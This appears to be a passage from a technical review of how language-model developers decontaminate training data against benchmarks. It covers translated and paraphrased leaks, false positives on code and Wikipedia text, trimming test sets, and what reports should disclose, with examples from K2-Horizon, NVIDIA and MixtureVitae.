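The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that searches for shared n-grams miss translations and all but the closest paraphrases. NVIDIA's search found Chinese translations of several problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions. Some also asked for a different quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. These samples share almost no n-grams with the benchmark, but a model that learns to solve them has learned the benchmark answers.

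A scan can also miss answers that appear without their questions. NVIDIA compared only the problem statements, so its search would not detect a list of answers or other files from a benchmark. Scoring the answer separately, as K2-Horizon does, helps when the answer is a distinctive paragraph but not when it is "B" or "42", because those strings occur in millions of documents.

Synthetic data built from benchmarks is harder to classify. In NVIDIA's data, some training prompts contained Terminal-Bench tasks almost word for word, but with different file paths and with computer setup instructions added at the start. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, were paraphrased, and some of its answers appeared as intermediate steps in solutions to other problems. An n-gram search would probably find the Terminal-Bench tasks but not the answers used as intermediate steps.

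Other synthetic data resembles a benchmark without containing any of its questions. The K2-Horizon developers generated 8.6 million documents that teach a model to obey requirements such as a word limit or a mandatory keyword. They based the types of requirement on IFEval, a benchmark that tests this skill, but wrote the tasks from their own templates and took no prompts from evaluation sets. These documents aren't contamination as usually defined, and no decontamination rule would remove them. Training on them could still raise a model's IFEval score more than it improves the model's general ability to follow instructions.

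### False alarms on common text

Code produces many false positives because so much of it is routine. Nguyen and colleagues flagged 341,554 documents in MixtureVitae as overlapping with HumanEval, about 2,000 for each of its 164 short Python problems. They attribute the overlap to common coding problems in public repositories, not to leaked tests. K2-Horizon's data contains far more source code, but its stricter rule removed only 341 documents for overlapping with HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with more thorough tests.

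Benchmarks that quote reference works cause a similar problem. MixtureVitae had 30,144 documents that matched BoolQ. BoolQ's passages, like SQuAD's, come from Wikipedia, which is also MixtureVitae's largest component. Deleting every match would remove many useful encyclopaedia articles for little benefit. If developers score questions and passages separately, they can keep the articles and still remove pages that copy the questions.

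MixtureVitae's rule for long documents has the opposite weakness, because it measures matches as a share of the document. Three matching 13-grams make up at least 0.1% of a document only if it has no more than 3,000 distinct 13-grams. The rule would miss a complete copy of a question with 48 13-grams in a book with more than 48,000 distinct 13-grams.

When a rule flags too much useful text, developers can remove questions from the test instead. Nguyen and colleagues deleted every test question that shared a 13-gram with the training data, which cut MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, from 500 questions to 331. GSM8K fell from 1,319 to 1,235 and IFEval from 541 to 429. The model's scores on MBPP and GSM8K hardly changed. This leaves the corpus intact, but a smaller test gives a less precise score, and the remaining questions may be easier or harder than those removed.

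### What a report should disclose

A reader learns little from a bare statement that developers decontaminated their data, since published rules have caught anything from one document in 700 to one in 250,000. To judge the scores, a reader needs to know:

- Which benchmarks the developers removed from the data. The K2-Horizon developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report, so anyone who tests the models on one of the others should check for leaks first.
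- Which datasets they scanned, including synthetic data and data for later training, and whether they finished. The *K2-Horizon* report names two collections that still awaited removal when its developers compiled their counts, with another 8,462 contaminated documents between them.
- The exact rule: how they normalised the text, the length of the n-grams, the threshold, whether it applies to the test item or to the training document, and which phrases they ignored.
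- How many documents they removed and how many test items those documents contained, for each benchmark. *MeditronFO* breaks down its removals by training set and benchmark, and also lists how many samples remained after each later filter.
- How many altered copies the search finds in a test like NVIDIA's. Without such a test, a low count may mean either clean data or a weak search.
- Whether they chose or wrote any training text to resemble a benchmark. Gowtham and colleagues removed 243 documents that overlapped with nine benchmarks, but they also trained a filter to favour web pages similar to those benchmarks' public practice questions. Their scores on these benchmarks may therefore overstate how well the models would do on other tasks.

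Developers can also publish the identifiers of the test questions that matched, so that others can recalculate the scores without them. The recalculation should include models trained on other data. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the matched IFEval questions, their model's score rose from 0.19 to 0.23, but the scores of all nine comparison models rose too, probably because the remaining questions were easier.
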